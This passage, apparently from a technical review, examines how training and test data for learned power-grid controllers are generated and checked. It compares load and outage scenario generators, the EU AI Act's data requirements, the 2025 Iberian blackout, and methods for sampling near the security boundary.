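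### Right separately, wrong together

A more basic weakness is that Stefani and colleagues compare one parameter at a time. They leave pairs of parameters to a separate completeness check and do not assess whether combinations occur in the right proportions. Suppose a grid controller operates in four kinds of hour:

| Hour | Share in operation | Share in the data |
|---|---|---|
| High demand, strong wind | 10% | 40% |
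| High demand, little wind | 40% | 10% |
| Low demand, strong wind | 40% | 10% |
| Low demand, little wind | 10% | 40% |

In both operation and the data, demand is high half the time and wind is strong half the time. Each parameter therefore has a divergence and a V of zero. Every pair of values occurs in the data, so they would also pass a pairwise completeness check. But the divergence between the two columns is 0.83, which fails on the researchers' own scale. If the controller fails in 5% of the hours with high demand and little wind, and in no others, tests with these data will show a failure rate of 0.5%, but the rate in operation will be 2%.

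Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes including the missing proportions in the definition of the domain. In his example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%, which both testers could have found by weighting their results by that ratio.

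Listing the probability of every combination of parameter values is impractical for a domain with many parameters. Wiesbrock therefore has the developer state how often each value occurs on its own and then describe known dependencies, such as warmer weather in summer. An algorithm fills in the rest of the joint distribution. He demonstrates the approach by modelling the domain of an automatic train.

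Weighting would also correct the grid example. Multiplying the 5% failure rate by the 40% of operating hours in which it applies gives the true rate of 2%, even though only 10% of the data come from such hours. A developer who knows the true proportions can therefore test rare or dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation. But the algorithm cannot identify a dependency that the developer does not know about.

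### What the law asks of electricity systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a similar but much vaguer requirement. For high-risk systems that learn from data, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will work, and developers must identify gaps and say how they will address them. A network trained on a standard research grid would presumably need more evidence before a utility could use it on its own grid.

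The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but it isn't clear how many learned controllers this covers. The preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. A controller that disconnects customers to prevent a grid collapse could well qualify, while one that only looks for the cheapest generator settings might not.

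These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity supply. Even then, the Act lets developers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. A grid developer, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, may therefore never have to satisfy an outside certifier.

EASA's NPA 2025-07 responds to the section of the Act that contains Article 10. Aviation is therefore getting detailed specifications for requirements that electricity companies may have to interpret largely on their own, although technical standards for the Act could help.

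In North America, the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) do not appear to require comparable evidence. Its transmission planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to simulate specified kinds of outage and show that the grid still performs acceptably. Planners could meet this requirement for a grid with a learned controller without the developer disclosing anything about the training data. The outage categories would still be a reasonable starting point for defining the controller's domain.

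### Conditions the developer did not foresee

All of these checks compare the data with a domain that someone wrote down, so they miss any condition the developer did not think of. EASA asks for some protection against this, including tests outside the domain and monitoring during operation. But developers also have to think of those tests, and a monitor can only react to what it measures.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* by deriving the domain from recorded operation. As in kernel density estimation, they place a smooth bump on each recorded state, here with a peak height of 1. To combine the bumps at any point, they subtract each bump's height there from one, multiply the results, and subtract the product from one. If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at some point,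 the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A point belongs to the domain if this value reaches a threshold. They set the threshold using held-back records, so that it excludes only a chosen share of legitimate states. If they know certain states are outside the domain, they narrow the nearby bumps until those states fall below a limit.

Deriving the domain from the data can capture relationships between parameters that an expert might miss. One test removed a region from the vertical collision avoidance data and checked whether the derived domain would wrongly include it. The convex hull of the remaining data included 54.7% of the test points from that region. The bumps included 4.2%, or 0.55% when the region's points were marked as outside.

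The derived domain was also very conservative. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of legitimate states, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the known domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights had not covered large parts of that domain. Over 99% of the test points it did accept were inside the known domain.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain includes any unsafe states in the records and excludes valid states that nobody recorded. Also, if a developer derives the domain from a data set and then measures how well the same data cover it, the score will be high almost by construction. It would be more informative to derive the domain from operating records, compare it with the one the experts wrote, and investigate the differences.

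A derived domain may be more useful as a warning during operation. Suppose a utility has no record of a large data centre disconnecting at peak demand. The derived domain would probably exclude that state, so a monitor could hand control back to human operators if it occurred. This would work only if the utility had recorded the data centre's load as a separate variable, because with only total demand recorded, the state could look like an ordinary hour with slightly lower demand.

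## How are load and outage scenarios generated for power grids?

Utilities rarely publish the load at each bus, so researchers simulate most of the data they use to train grid controllers. They usually follow four steps:

1. Choose a base grid, which is a file that lists every bus, line, generator and limit, with one nominal value for each load.
2. Change the loads and sometimes also the generators' costs, the lines' electrical properties or the list of components in service.
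3. Solve the physics, either with an OPF, which chooses the generator settings, or with a power flow, which takes them as given.
4. Keep the case if the calculation finds a solution, and otherwise discard it.

The last step can discard valid cases because the solver, which repeatedly improves an initial guess, may fail even when a solution exists. In *PF∆*, Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025) ran a standard power flow solver on cases with known solutions, starting with every voltage at its nominal value. It solved 95.2% of the cases for a 57-bus grid, 65.7% for the 118-bus grid and 43.4% for a 500-bus grid. Rivera and colleagues used a more robust solver to build their own data.

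### Why the common method misses busy and quiet hours

The most common way to vary loads is to multiply each one by its own random number, for instance between 0.8 and 1.2. Baù, Perbellini and Grillo (2025), in *A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning*, list 15 earlier studies that varied loads around their nominal values. Eight used a range of ±20%, five ±10% and two ±70%.

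Drawing each load independently and uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2 times its nominal value gives each load a reasonable spread but hardly changes the total. Each load has a standard deviation of 0.2/√3, or 11.5% of nominal. With 99 equal loads, high and low values mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 11.5%/√99, or about 1.2%. Total load is then within 2.3% of nominal in about 95% of cases. It differs from nominal by more than 5% in fewer than one case in 60,000, so a data set of 10,000 cases would probably contain none. Real demand changes by much more than 5% between night and day.

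Wider ranges help less than one might expect, and larger grids make the problem worse:

| Range of each load | Standard deviation of the total, 99 equal loads | Same, 2,000 equal loads |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| ±20% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| ±70% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| ±100% | 5.8% | 1.3% |

Real loads differ in size, which widens the spread somewhat, but the total still concentrates as long as no single load dominates it.

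Total load largely determines which generators run. Suppose a grid has three 100 MW generators, one cheap, one mid-priced and one expensive, and no line limits. If demand stays between 146 and 154 MW, the cheap generator produces 100 MW, the mid-priced one produces between 46 and 54 MW, and the expensive one produces nothing. A neural network could learn two of the three outputs as constants. If demand ranges from 50 to 250 MW instead, each generator's output varies over part of that range.

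Baù and colleagues found this effect in data that vary each load by ±20%. They used the public data set OPFData and generated data the same way for grids it lacks. In the five largest grids they tested (500 to 4,661 buses), the output of at least 80% of generators barely varied. A network trained and tested on such data can score very well without learning how to respond to demand.

### Sampling every load pattern the grid could serve

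In *OPF-Learn*, Joswig-Jones, Baker and Zamzam (2021) tried to sample every load pattern the grid could serve, not only those near the nominal loads. Their method starts with a deliberately large region of load patterns. Each load can range from zero to the most the grid could deliver to that bus, reactive demand is between zero and active demand, and total load cannot exceed total generating capacity. These limits form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents.

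The method then samples the region by "hit-and-run". Starting from a point inside, it moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the region, then solves the OPF for the loads at the new point. It repeats this from each new point, and over many steps the points spread evenly through the region.

Many of these load patterns are impossible to serve, so the method removes parts of the region as it runs. It uses a relaxation, a simplified version of the OPF problem whose set of solvable load patterns is convex and contains every pattern the real grid can serve. If a pattern has no solution in the relaxation, the real grid cannot serve it.

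Suppose a grid has two loads, and the method samples 300 MW and 200 MW. The relaxation cannot solve this pattern, and the nearest one it can solve is 260 MW and 170 MW. The method draws a line through that nearest point, perpendicular to the direction between the two patterns. The line is 4x + 3y = 1,550, where x and y are the two loads in MW. Because the solvable set is convex, none of it can lie on the sampled pattern's side of the line, so the method discards that whole side. This cut is called an infeasibility certificate. With it, the method does not have to test 320 MW and 100 MW, for example, since 4 × 320 + 3 × 100 = 1,580, which is more than 1,550.

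Joswig-Jones and colleagues compared the result with the usual ±20% method by counting distinct active sets (the lists of limits that the solutions reach) in 10,000 cases:

| Grid | OPF-Learn | Independent loads, ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 buses | 774 | 13 |
| 14 buses | 6,938 | 7 |
| 30 buses | 9,931 | 7 |
| 57 buses | 9,958 | 33 |
| 118 buses | 9,980 | 2,731 |

The counts include voltage and line-flow limits as well as generator limits, so they are much higher than the five Liu and colleagues reported for the 118-bus grid.

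With 9,980 distinct active sets in 10,000 cases, at least 9,960 must have appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that at least 99.6% of further cases would have an active set not yet seen. This estimate is rough because successive hit-and-run samples are not independent, but it suggests that larger grids have too many active sets for anyone to sample them all.

### Pushing the solutions apart

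Ventura Nadal and Chevalier (2023), in *Scalable Bilevel Optimization for Generating Maximally Representative OPF Datasets*, choose loads based on the OPF solutions those loads produce. Their method, RAMBO, nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the ordinary OPF for given loads, and the outer problem searches for the loads whose solution is as far as possible from the solutions already in the data set.

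RAMBO measures how far a new solution is from each earlier one in generator output, load and voltage, then adds up the logarithms of these distances. Because of the logarithm, increasing the distance to one solution from 1 to 2 improves the score as much as increasing the distance to another from 100 to 200, which strongly steers the search away from near-duplicates.

Solving one problem inside another is difficult, so RAMBO replaces the inner problem with a slightly loosened version of the equations that its solution must satisfy. To save time, it compares each candidate with only a random selection of earlier cases and variables. It then fixes the loads it found and solves an ordinary OPF, so that the stored solution is a true OPF solution.

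Ventura Nadal and Chevalier compared RAMBO with independent random sampling of loads. Both methods could vary each load from half to double its nominal value. On the 57-bus grid, the average load range was almost the same for both methods, but with RAMBO the average voltage range was 2.8 times as wide and the average generator output range was 2.3 times as wide. On the 118-bus grid, RAMBO reached 48 lower voltage limits, while random sampling reached none. However, each data set had only 100 cases, so random sampling had little chance of finding rare outcomes.

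### Sampling total load evenly

HEDGeOPF, a method by Baù and colleagues, fixes the problem of total load more directly. It first draws a total uniformly at random from the allowed range, then uses hit-and-run sampling to choose individual loads that add up to nearly that total. The tolerance is only 0.1% of the range of totals, because with a wider band the samples would gather on the side nearest the centre.

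If the grid cannot serve the chosen loads, HEDGeOPF lets the solver change them but heavily penalizes each megawatt of change. The solver therefore tends to find a nearby load pattern that the grid can serve, which saves a case that would otherwise be discarded. After each batch, the method draws more samples at total loads where few cases have succeeded. As a side effect, the final data may depend on which cases the solver could easily repair.

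The same paper proposes three measures of a data set's quality:

- **Spread** is how evenly a variable fills its range. The researchers divide the range into bins, such as 100, and calculate the Shannon entropy, which is the sum of −p × log p over all bins, where p is a bin's share of the cases. They divide the result by its largest possible value. A generator that always produces the same output scores 0%, one that is at its minimum half the time and its maximum the other half scores 15%, and one that uses all 100 bins equally scores 100%.
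- **Difference between cases** is how much the limits reached in one case differ from those in another. Each variable is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or at neither. If two cases differ in this respect for three of ten generators, they are 30% apart, and the score is the average over all pairs of cases.
- **Frequency of limits** is how often the solutions reach each limit that they reach at least once. The measure counts each frequency only up to 50%, and methods that reach fewer limits score lower.

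The researchers generated 10,000 cases with each method and used the first 10,000 cases of OPFData as a reference. All the other methods let active load vary by up to 100%. These are some of the scores for the 118-bus grid, in percent:

| Method | Spread of generator output | Spread of voltages | Frequency of generator output limits | Frequency of voltage limits | Frequency of line limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
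| OPFData (±20%) | 10.8 | 28.2 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Independent loads (±100%) | 18.1 | 49.2 | 20.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| OPF-Learn | 19.3 | 51.3 | 18.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| RAMBO | 21.7 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| HEDGeOPF | 24.7 | 58.2 | 32.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

OPF-Learn explores the whole load region but was overall no better than independent random loads. Good coverage of the loads does not guarantee varied solutions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional load region has nearly the same total load. Sampling the region evenly therefore produces a narrow range of totals and similar generator settings.

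This seems to contradict OPF-Learn's huge lead in active sets, but there are two likely explanations. Joswig-Jones and colleagues compared their method with loads that varied by only 20%, so part of the lead probably came from the wider range. Also, two active sets count as distinct even if they differ in only one limit out of hundreds.

RAMBO was the best overall, mainly because it reached voltage limits far more often. But its hardest step took 92 seconds per case on the 118-bus grid, compared with 0.8 seconds for HEDGeOPF's. At those rates, solving 10,000 cases one after another would take nearly 11 days with RAMBO and a little over two hours with HEDGeOPF. The researchers could not run RAMBO on the larger grids, while HEDGeOPF worked on grids of up to 4,661 buses. On a 2,000-bus grid, two HEDGeOPF cases differed in 44.5% of generator output states on average, compared with 5.6% for independent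 loads and 0.4% for OPFData.

No method reached line limits often, and on the 57-bus grid none did so more than 1.3% of the time. A low overload rate in tests on that grid is therefore weak evidence that a network can avoid overloads, because almost none of the test cases would challenge it.

Baù and colleagues did not train any networks on these data, so their comparison does not show that a higher score produces a better controller. Their scores are also higher when the data are spread evenly, whether or not real operating conditions are. Every total load is about equally common in HEDGeOPF's data, while a real grid is rarely at its highest or lowest loads. A developer would therefore have to weight the test results by how often each load occurs in practice before estimating a failure rate in operation.

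### Adding outages and different generator settings

All the methods above were tested with every line in service and every generator's costs fixed. When costs are fixed, the cheapest generators run at full output in nearly every case, which limits the data. Rivera and colleagues vary loads, costs and outages together in PF∆, a public data set of 859,800 solved cases on six grids with 14 to 2,000 buses.

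One approach draws the loads with OPF-Learn's method. For outages, it chooses with equal probability among removing up to two generators, removing up to two lines, removing one of each, and removing nothing. It also shuffles costs among the generators, so a plant that is cheap in one case may be expensive in the next. Finally, it solves an optimal power flow (OPF) that omits the limits on line flows, generators' reactive power, and voltages at buses without generators. The solution can therefore include overloads, which a tool for analysing outages has to detect.

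PF∆ also contains cases close to the point where the power flow has no solution. To find them, the researchers increase all loads and generation in an ordinary case in small steps towards 2.5 times their original values. They solve the power flow at each step until voltage is about to collapse, and keep the last five points.

Removing the limits makes the scenarios less realistic, because they then include states in which an operator would not plan to run a grid. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2025), in *gridfm-datakit-v1*, examined PF∆ and found overloads in every case. They also found that more than 75% of the cases broke the reactive power limits at the same two buses.

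The gridfm-datakit software uses a different order of steps to produce overloads. It solves an ordinary OPF with all components in service, fixes the generator settings, removes components and then solves a power flow without adjusting those settings. The result resembles the grid just after an unexpected outage, before anyone has responded. In its developers' comparison, 79% of gridfm-datakit cases had at least one overloaded line or transformer, but 1.2% of lines and transformers were overloaded across all cases, compared with 8% in PF∆.

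gridfm-datakit multiplies each load's nominal value by a factor shared across the whole grid, which follows a real record of total demand, and by a random factor specific to that load. For example, a nominal 50 MW load with a shared factor of 0.7 and its own factor of 1.1 becomes 50 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 38.5 MW. The shared factor produces the hours of high and low total demand that sampling each load independently misses.

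It also makes loads rise and fall together. If the shared factor is drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1 and each load's own factor between 0.8 and 1.2, the correlation between any two loads is about 0.6, whether they are in the same city or at opposite ends of the country. The data would therefore be very unlikely to include a heat wave in one region with mild weather elsewhere.

The software can remove any number of components, by listing all combinations or drawing them at random. Random drawing covers only a small part of the possibilities. If a developer draws 200,000 random triples of lines on the 118-bus grid, any particular triple has about a 17% chance of appearing, and a triple that does appear will usually have only one load pattern. Random triples also don't reflect common causes, such as a storm that brings down several lines in the same valley. The software rejects outages that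 would split the grid into separate parts, so its data contain no such splits.

Puech and colleagues also vary the resistance and reactance of lines, which most other data sets hold fixed. This table summarises what the main methods change:

| Method | Loads | Components removed | Generator costs | Cases that break limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPFData | Each separately, ±20% | Up to one | Fixed | No |
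| OPF-Learn | Throughout the region the grid might serve | None | Fixed | No |
| RAMBO | Chosen to spread the solutions | None | Fixed | No |
| HEDGeOPF | Total load drawn evenly | None | Fixed | No |
| PF∆ | As in OPF-Learn | Up to two | Shuffled | Yes |
| gridfm-datakit | Real total, with separate variation for each load | Any number | Shuffled or scaled | Yes, in power flow mode |

### Comparing simulated data with a real grid

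Generated data can be varied without resembling data from a real grid. In *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) made a rare direct comparison of the two, using measurements from Hydro-Québec's transmission grid. The utility recorded the grid's state every 30 minutes throughout 2024, and the researchers reduced the grid to about 1,200 buses and 1,600 lines and transformers. They gave gridfm-datakit only the base grid and its electrical properties, then compared 15,000 cases it generated with 15,000 real ones.

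The spread of each kind of variable, again measured by entropy, was close to that in the real data, except for reactive demand, which varied slightly less than in the real data. Puech and colleagues attribute this difference to the shared factor, which moves active and reactive demand together.

This is encouraging but weak evidence of realism, because entropy measures only how widely values are spread. With 100 bins, a data set spread evenly over the lower half of a range and another spread evenly over the upper half both score 85%, although they share no values. The comparison also covers only one variable at a time, so it would miss wrong combinations, like the hours of high demand and little wind in the earlier example. The researchers developed the software and worked with Hydro-Québec, so an independent comparison of combinations on other grids would be much stronger evidence.

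### Can a generative model go beyond its data?

In all these methods, a person decides how loads and outages vary. A generative model instead learns this from examples and produces new ones, much as image generators do. Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model in *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution*. During training, they add more and more noise to real examples, and the model learns to remove it. The model can then start from pure noise and generate a new example.

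The model first generates the grid's layout and the properties of its buses, then the electrical properties of its lines, and finally the loads over time. Each stage depends on the results of the earlier ones, so the loads should suit the grid. This matters because a realistic layout and a realistic load pattern may be impossible to operate together.

After this training, the researchers run a power flow on generated examples and reward the model when the calculation finds a solution and the solution breaks few limits. The score for limits is e^(−τv), where v is the total size of the violations and τ sets how strictly they are penalized. With τ = 10, a total violation of 0.1 scores 0.37 and one of 0.5 scores less than 0.01. The model must increase its reward while staying close to the distribution of the original data.

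Such a model can produce combinations that are not in its training examples. If some examples have high demand and others have few lines, it may generate a grid with both. But there is little reason to expect it to produce a kind of event missing from its examples, since training penalises departures from them. If the records contain no double outages, the model cannot learn from them how often double outages occur or which components fail together.

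The reward also steers the model away from scenarios that break limits, which are often the ones needed to test a controller. Reversing the reward could help find dangerous cases, but the generated scenarios would then no longer reflect how common those cases are. Xiao and colleagues also assign reactive demand at random in the power flow they use for scoring, rather than learning it from the records.

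### What the generators hold fixed

Every method leaves some conditions unchanged, and several of these were important in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. An expert panel appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published a factual report on the blackout in October 2025.

The panel describes a chain reaction of rising voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage oscillated across the grid, and the steps operators took to calm the oscillations also raised the voltage. Power plants then began to disconnect, and the grid lost more than 2,000 MW of generation in under half a minute. Many of these plants had been holding voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. The grid also disconnected customers automatically, which helps when generation is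 short, but this did not stop the collapse because removing load also tends to raise voltage.

Many of Spain's wind and solar plants were operating at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power followed their active output and did not respond to voltage. PF∆ and gridfm-datakit are the two data sources above that allow broken limits, so they are the most likely to include something similar:

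| Condition in the blackout | Do the two data sources include it? |
|---|---|
| Voltage above its limit | It can occur in both |
| Loss of several plants | Up to two in PF∆, any number in gridfm-datakit, but drawn at random |
| Plants that do not regulate voltage | No, they model generators as holding a set voltage |
| Plants that disconnect because voltage is high | No, outages are chosen before the voltage is calculated |
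| Oscillations | No, each case is a single settled state |
| Separation from the neighbouring grid | gridfm-datakit rejects outages that split the grid |

PF∆'s near-collapse cases do not cover conditions like those in Spain, where voltage rose. PF∆ produces these cases by raising all loads and generation, which lowers voltage. A developer could therefore report thousands of near-collapse cases and still have none with rising voltage.

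The blackout is an example of a condition that these data sets do not cover. The panel traces the collapse to voltage control and plant disconnections, not to a learned controller. ENTSO-E described it as the first blackout of this kind in continental Europe, so even if engineers knew that high voltage was a danger, a model trained on European operating records would not have had an earlier example to learn from.

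A developer could add part of the missing behaviour fairly easily. Developers can model plants at a fixed power factor as negative loads, although OPF-Learn would need to sample loads below its current minimum of zero. To roughly approximate the chain reaction, the software could disconnect every plant whose voltage is above its trip setting after each power flow, then solve again until no more plants disconnect. Reproducing the oscillations would require simulating how the grid changes from moment to moment, which takes far more computing time per case and needs data on each plant's control system that the base grid file does not contain.

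## Should training samples be concentrated near the limit of safe operation?

Data that vary loads and outages widely may still contain few cases close to the security boundary. Thams and colleagues checked all of the roughly 2.5 million generator settings for one load profile on a 14-bus grid and found only 1,457, or 0.06%, close to the boundary. Historical records rarely include such cases either, so some researchers deliberately sample near the boundary.

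The reasoning is easiest to see with one variable. Suppose a line overloads when a nearby generator produces more than 137 MW. Samples at 20, 60, 180 and 220 MW show only that the limit is between 60 and 180 MW. Samples at 135 and 139 MW narrow that range to 4 MW, and the first four samples then add nothing about where the limit is. On a real grid the limit is a curved surface in many variables, so a model needs many such pairs of samples along it.

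A second reason applies when an optimiser uses the model. *Transient Stability-Constrained OPF* (Garcia, LoGiudice and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict whether generator settings are stable, then used a solver to find the cheapest settings that the network classified as stable. If stability costs money, those settings lie right at the network's estimate of the stability boundary. The paper points out that random test inputs do not represent the settings a solver picks, which may lie where the network is poorly trained. It therefore used an optimiser to find new training points near the boundary, retraining the network along the way. On a small model of Hawaii's grid, some versions of the network led to stable settings in every load case where ordinary optimal power flow (OPF) had produced unstable ones.

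### Walking towards the boundary

In their 2018 method, Thams and colleagues call an operating point secure if the grid can lose any one line from a list without breaking a limit, and if small disturbances die out quickly enough. They measure the second condition, small-signal stability, by the damping ratio of the slowest-fading oscillation. At a ratio of 3%, each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before, and below zero the swings grow. They require at least 3% to leave a margin, so a point at 2.9% counts as insecure although its oscillations would still fade. They count points between 2.75% and 3.25% as close to the boundary.

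The method first discards settings that cannot work. For a sampled generator setting, it calculates the distance to the nearest setting that a relaxation (the simplified OPF described earlier) allows. No workable setting can be closer than that, so the method discards every setting within that distance of the sample. On the 14-bus grid, this removed up to 70% of the settings.

The method then takes "directed walks" from the remaining samples. It changes each generator's output slightly to see how the damping ratio responds, then moves in the direction that brings the ratio towards 3% fastest. Suppose the ratio is 3.9%, and one extra megawatt lowers it by 0.02 percentage points at generator A and 0.01 at generator B. The walk then raises A's output twice as much as B's. A step of 20 MW at A and 10 MW at B lowers the ratio to about 3.4%, and a smaller step of 10 MW and 5 MW lowers it to 3.15%,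 which is inside the band. Once inside the band, the method also tests all the neighbouring points and continues in the smallest possible steps, one generator at a time.

During a walk, the method considers only the outage that a quick ranking rates as most critical. Afterwards it tests every point that looks secure or nearly secure against the whole list of outages. These tests took two thirds of the computing time on a 162-bus grid.

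On the 14-bus grid, the walks found all 1,457 points in under four minutes, while checking every setting took over nine hours. On the 162-bus grid, they found 183,295 points near the boundary in 37 hours. Importance sampling, which draws more samples from areas where earlier ones came close to the boundary, found 901 such points in about the same time.

Other methods use a classifier to choose the next samples. *Small-Signal Stability Manifolds in Converter-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) does this for the control settings of power converters. A classifier trained on random samples estimates the probability of stability for each of a much larger set of candidates, and these estimates guide which candidates are added near the stability boundary.

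### Cutting away settings that cannot work

Spheres remove little of the space when there are many variables. *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications* (Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) instead uses separating hyperplanes to cut the space of generator outputs and voltages, plus uncertain wind and load in some cases. OPF-Learn makes the same kind of cut in the space of load patterns.

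Suppose two generator outputs are each scaled from 0 to 1. The method samples the setting (0.9, 0.8), and the nearest setting the relaxation allows is (0.6, 0.4), which is 0.5 away. A circle of that radius around the sample rules out about 36% of the square, while the straight cut through (0.6, 0.4) rules out 52.5%.

The larger cut removes no allowed settings because the set of allowed settings is convex. If an allowed setting lay on the sample's side of the cut, some points between it and (0.6, 0.4) would also be allowed and would be closer to the sample than (0.6, 0.4), which the method has already shown to be the closest allowed setting.

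With more variables, the difference is much larger. Using up to 50 cuts, Venzke and colleagues reduced the unclassified share of the space to about 10^-5 with hyperplanes, but only to about 10^-1 with spheres. Hyperplanes also leave a region with flat sides, so hit-and-run sampling can draw new points directly from it.

Their most extreme result was for a 300-bus grid with 125 variables, where tighter variable ranges and 1,000 hyperplanes left 3.4 × 10^-40 of the original volume. The share is this small largely because there are so many variables. Narrowing each range to about 48% of its width would reduce the volume by the same amount. Across 15 test cases, the median remaining share was 7 × 10^-8, so a developer sampling the original space at random would need about 14 million draws on average to hit the remaining region once.

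The remaining region can also contain insecure settings, because the relaxation allows some settings that the real grid does not. For the 300-bus grid, the reported shares suggest that hardly any of 10,000 samples from this region were secure. Venzke and colleagues therefore used an optimiser to move insecure samples to a nearby secure setting, then drew more samples around the secure settings they found. On average, 46.5% of the points in their final data sets were secure.

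### Do boundary samples make a model more accurate?

Thams and colleagues trained one decision tree, which classifies points through a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether the flow on a line exceeds some value, on the data from their walks and another on the data from importance sampling. The first tree classified 85.9% of test points correctly and the second 73.0%. After correcting for how common each answer is, the second did no better than guessing. But the researchers matched the training sets by computing time, not by number of samples, so the first tree may have benefited from more data as well as better-placed data. Also, half of the test points came from their own method and half from importance sampling.

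Venzke and colleagues found that training only on boundary samples can reduce accuracy. They trained neural networks either on the full data or only on the samples from the boundary stage, and tested both on the full range of data. On the 162-bus grid with outages, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 31.9%. Only 23% of the points in that data set were secure, so always answering "insecure" would have been right about 77% of the time. But on the 39-bus grid with outages, accuracy barely changed (81.0% and 80.4%). The boundary sets were much smaller than the full data sets, which could explain part of the loss.

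*A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison. The toolbox combines the hyperplanes with directed walks and then repairs points that break a limit. A secure point must stay within all limits with every component in service and have a damping ratio of at least 3%. The experiments did not include outages.

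They created three datasets for each of two grids, with 39 and 162 buses. One came from spreading samples evenly over the whole space, one from importance sampling and one from the toolbox. They took 10,000 points from each, using three quarters for training and the rest for testing. In the toolbox data, 85% of the points for the 39-bus grid and 79% for the 162-bus grid were in the band from 2.75% to 3.25%, compared with about 3% in an initial set of evenly spread samples.

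The researchers scored their trees with F1, which is 2T/(2T + F + M), where T is the number of secure points the tree classifies as secure, F is the number of insecure points it classifies as secure, and M is the number of secure points it classifies as insecure. A tree that classifies 90 of 100 secure points and 10 of 100 insecure points as secure scores 0.90. The last column below uses only toolbox points with a damping ratio between 2.9% and 3.1%.

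| Grid | Training data | Even test set | Importance test set | Toolbox test set | Boundary test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | Even | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 39 buses | Importance | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 39 buses | Toolbox | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 162 buses | Even | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 162 buses | Importance | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 162 buses | Toolbox | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

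On evenly spread test points, trees trained on toolbox data did nearly as well as the others, or better, so concentrating samples near the boundary did little harm to their performance elsewhere. A reviewer who tests such a model only on evenly spread points can miss poor performance at the boundary. On the 162-bus grid, the tree trained on evenly spread data scored 0.98 on evenly spread test points but 0.42 at the boundary.

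The boundary scores are still poor. If half of the points in a test set are secure, a tree that classifies every point as secure has an F1 score of 0.67, so 0.77 and 0.72 are only small improvements. F1 also weights both kinds of error equally, although classifying an insecure point as secure is far more dangerous than the reverse.

The balance between secure and insecure points also mattered. For the 162-bus grid, the researchers generated another toolbox data set with an uneven mix and drew two training sets from it, one at random and one with equal numbers of secure and insecure points. Using the balanced set instead of the random one raised the score at the boundary from 0.59 to 0.85 and the score on evenly spread points from 0.90 to 0.97. This is probably because, if 90% of the training points are insecure, a tree can be right 90% of the time by classifying every point as insecure, so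 locating the boundary adds little to its training accuracy.

The toolbox results don't necessarily contradict the failure of boundary-only training in 2019, because 15% to 21% of the toolbox points were outside the band and the models were different. A small decision tree makes one prediction for a whole region, so its prediction near the boundary often extends to points far away, whereas a neural network's output can change where it has no data. Giraud and colleagues conclude that a data set also needs points far from the boundary, and they found that the walks missed part of the boundary in one case. A mixture of points near the boundary and far from it therefore seems best, but these experiments don't show what the proportions should be.

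### Choosing outages by their impact

A network that proposes generator settings may need a different kind of difficult training case. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* that such networks make their worst errors at the edge of the range of training inputs, and that training on a wider range than the network will face reduces these errors. This edge is not the security boundary, since a load pattern there may be safe.

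Another option is to choose cases by their consequences. Arowolo and Cremer (2025), in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained a graph neural network on 270,000 cases for the 118-bus grid with everything in service, then tested it on cases with one line, transformer or generator out. The network can accept a grid with a missing component because it represents the grid as connected components. The average optimality gap, which is the difference in cost between the network's proposed settings and the solver's, was 6.9%.

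They then added the 100 most expensive cases from the single-outage training data (under 0.1% of those data) and retrained the network. The average gap fell to 1.4%.

The 118-bus grid has 186 lines and 54 generators, so up to 240 single outages are possible, and the 100 added cases can include fewer than half of them. The added cases would score poorly on a count of outages, yet they removed most of the average cost error. In expensive cases, many limits often force the solver away from the cheapest generators, and the network may learn more from such a case than from another ordinary one.

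But Arowolo and Cremer did not report a comparison with 100 randomly chosen outage cases. Perhaps any 100 would have helped almost as much, because the network's earlier training data contained no outages. Loads and generator costs also varied in their data, the costs by up to 50%, so some of the 100 cases may have been expensive because demand or prices were high. Ranking cases by how much the outage itself raises the cost would separate these effects. A developer could test whether the choice of cases matters by training one network on 100 random cases, another on 100 spread over as many outages as possible and a third on the 100 with the largest cost increases, then comparing their errors.

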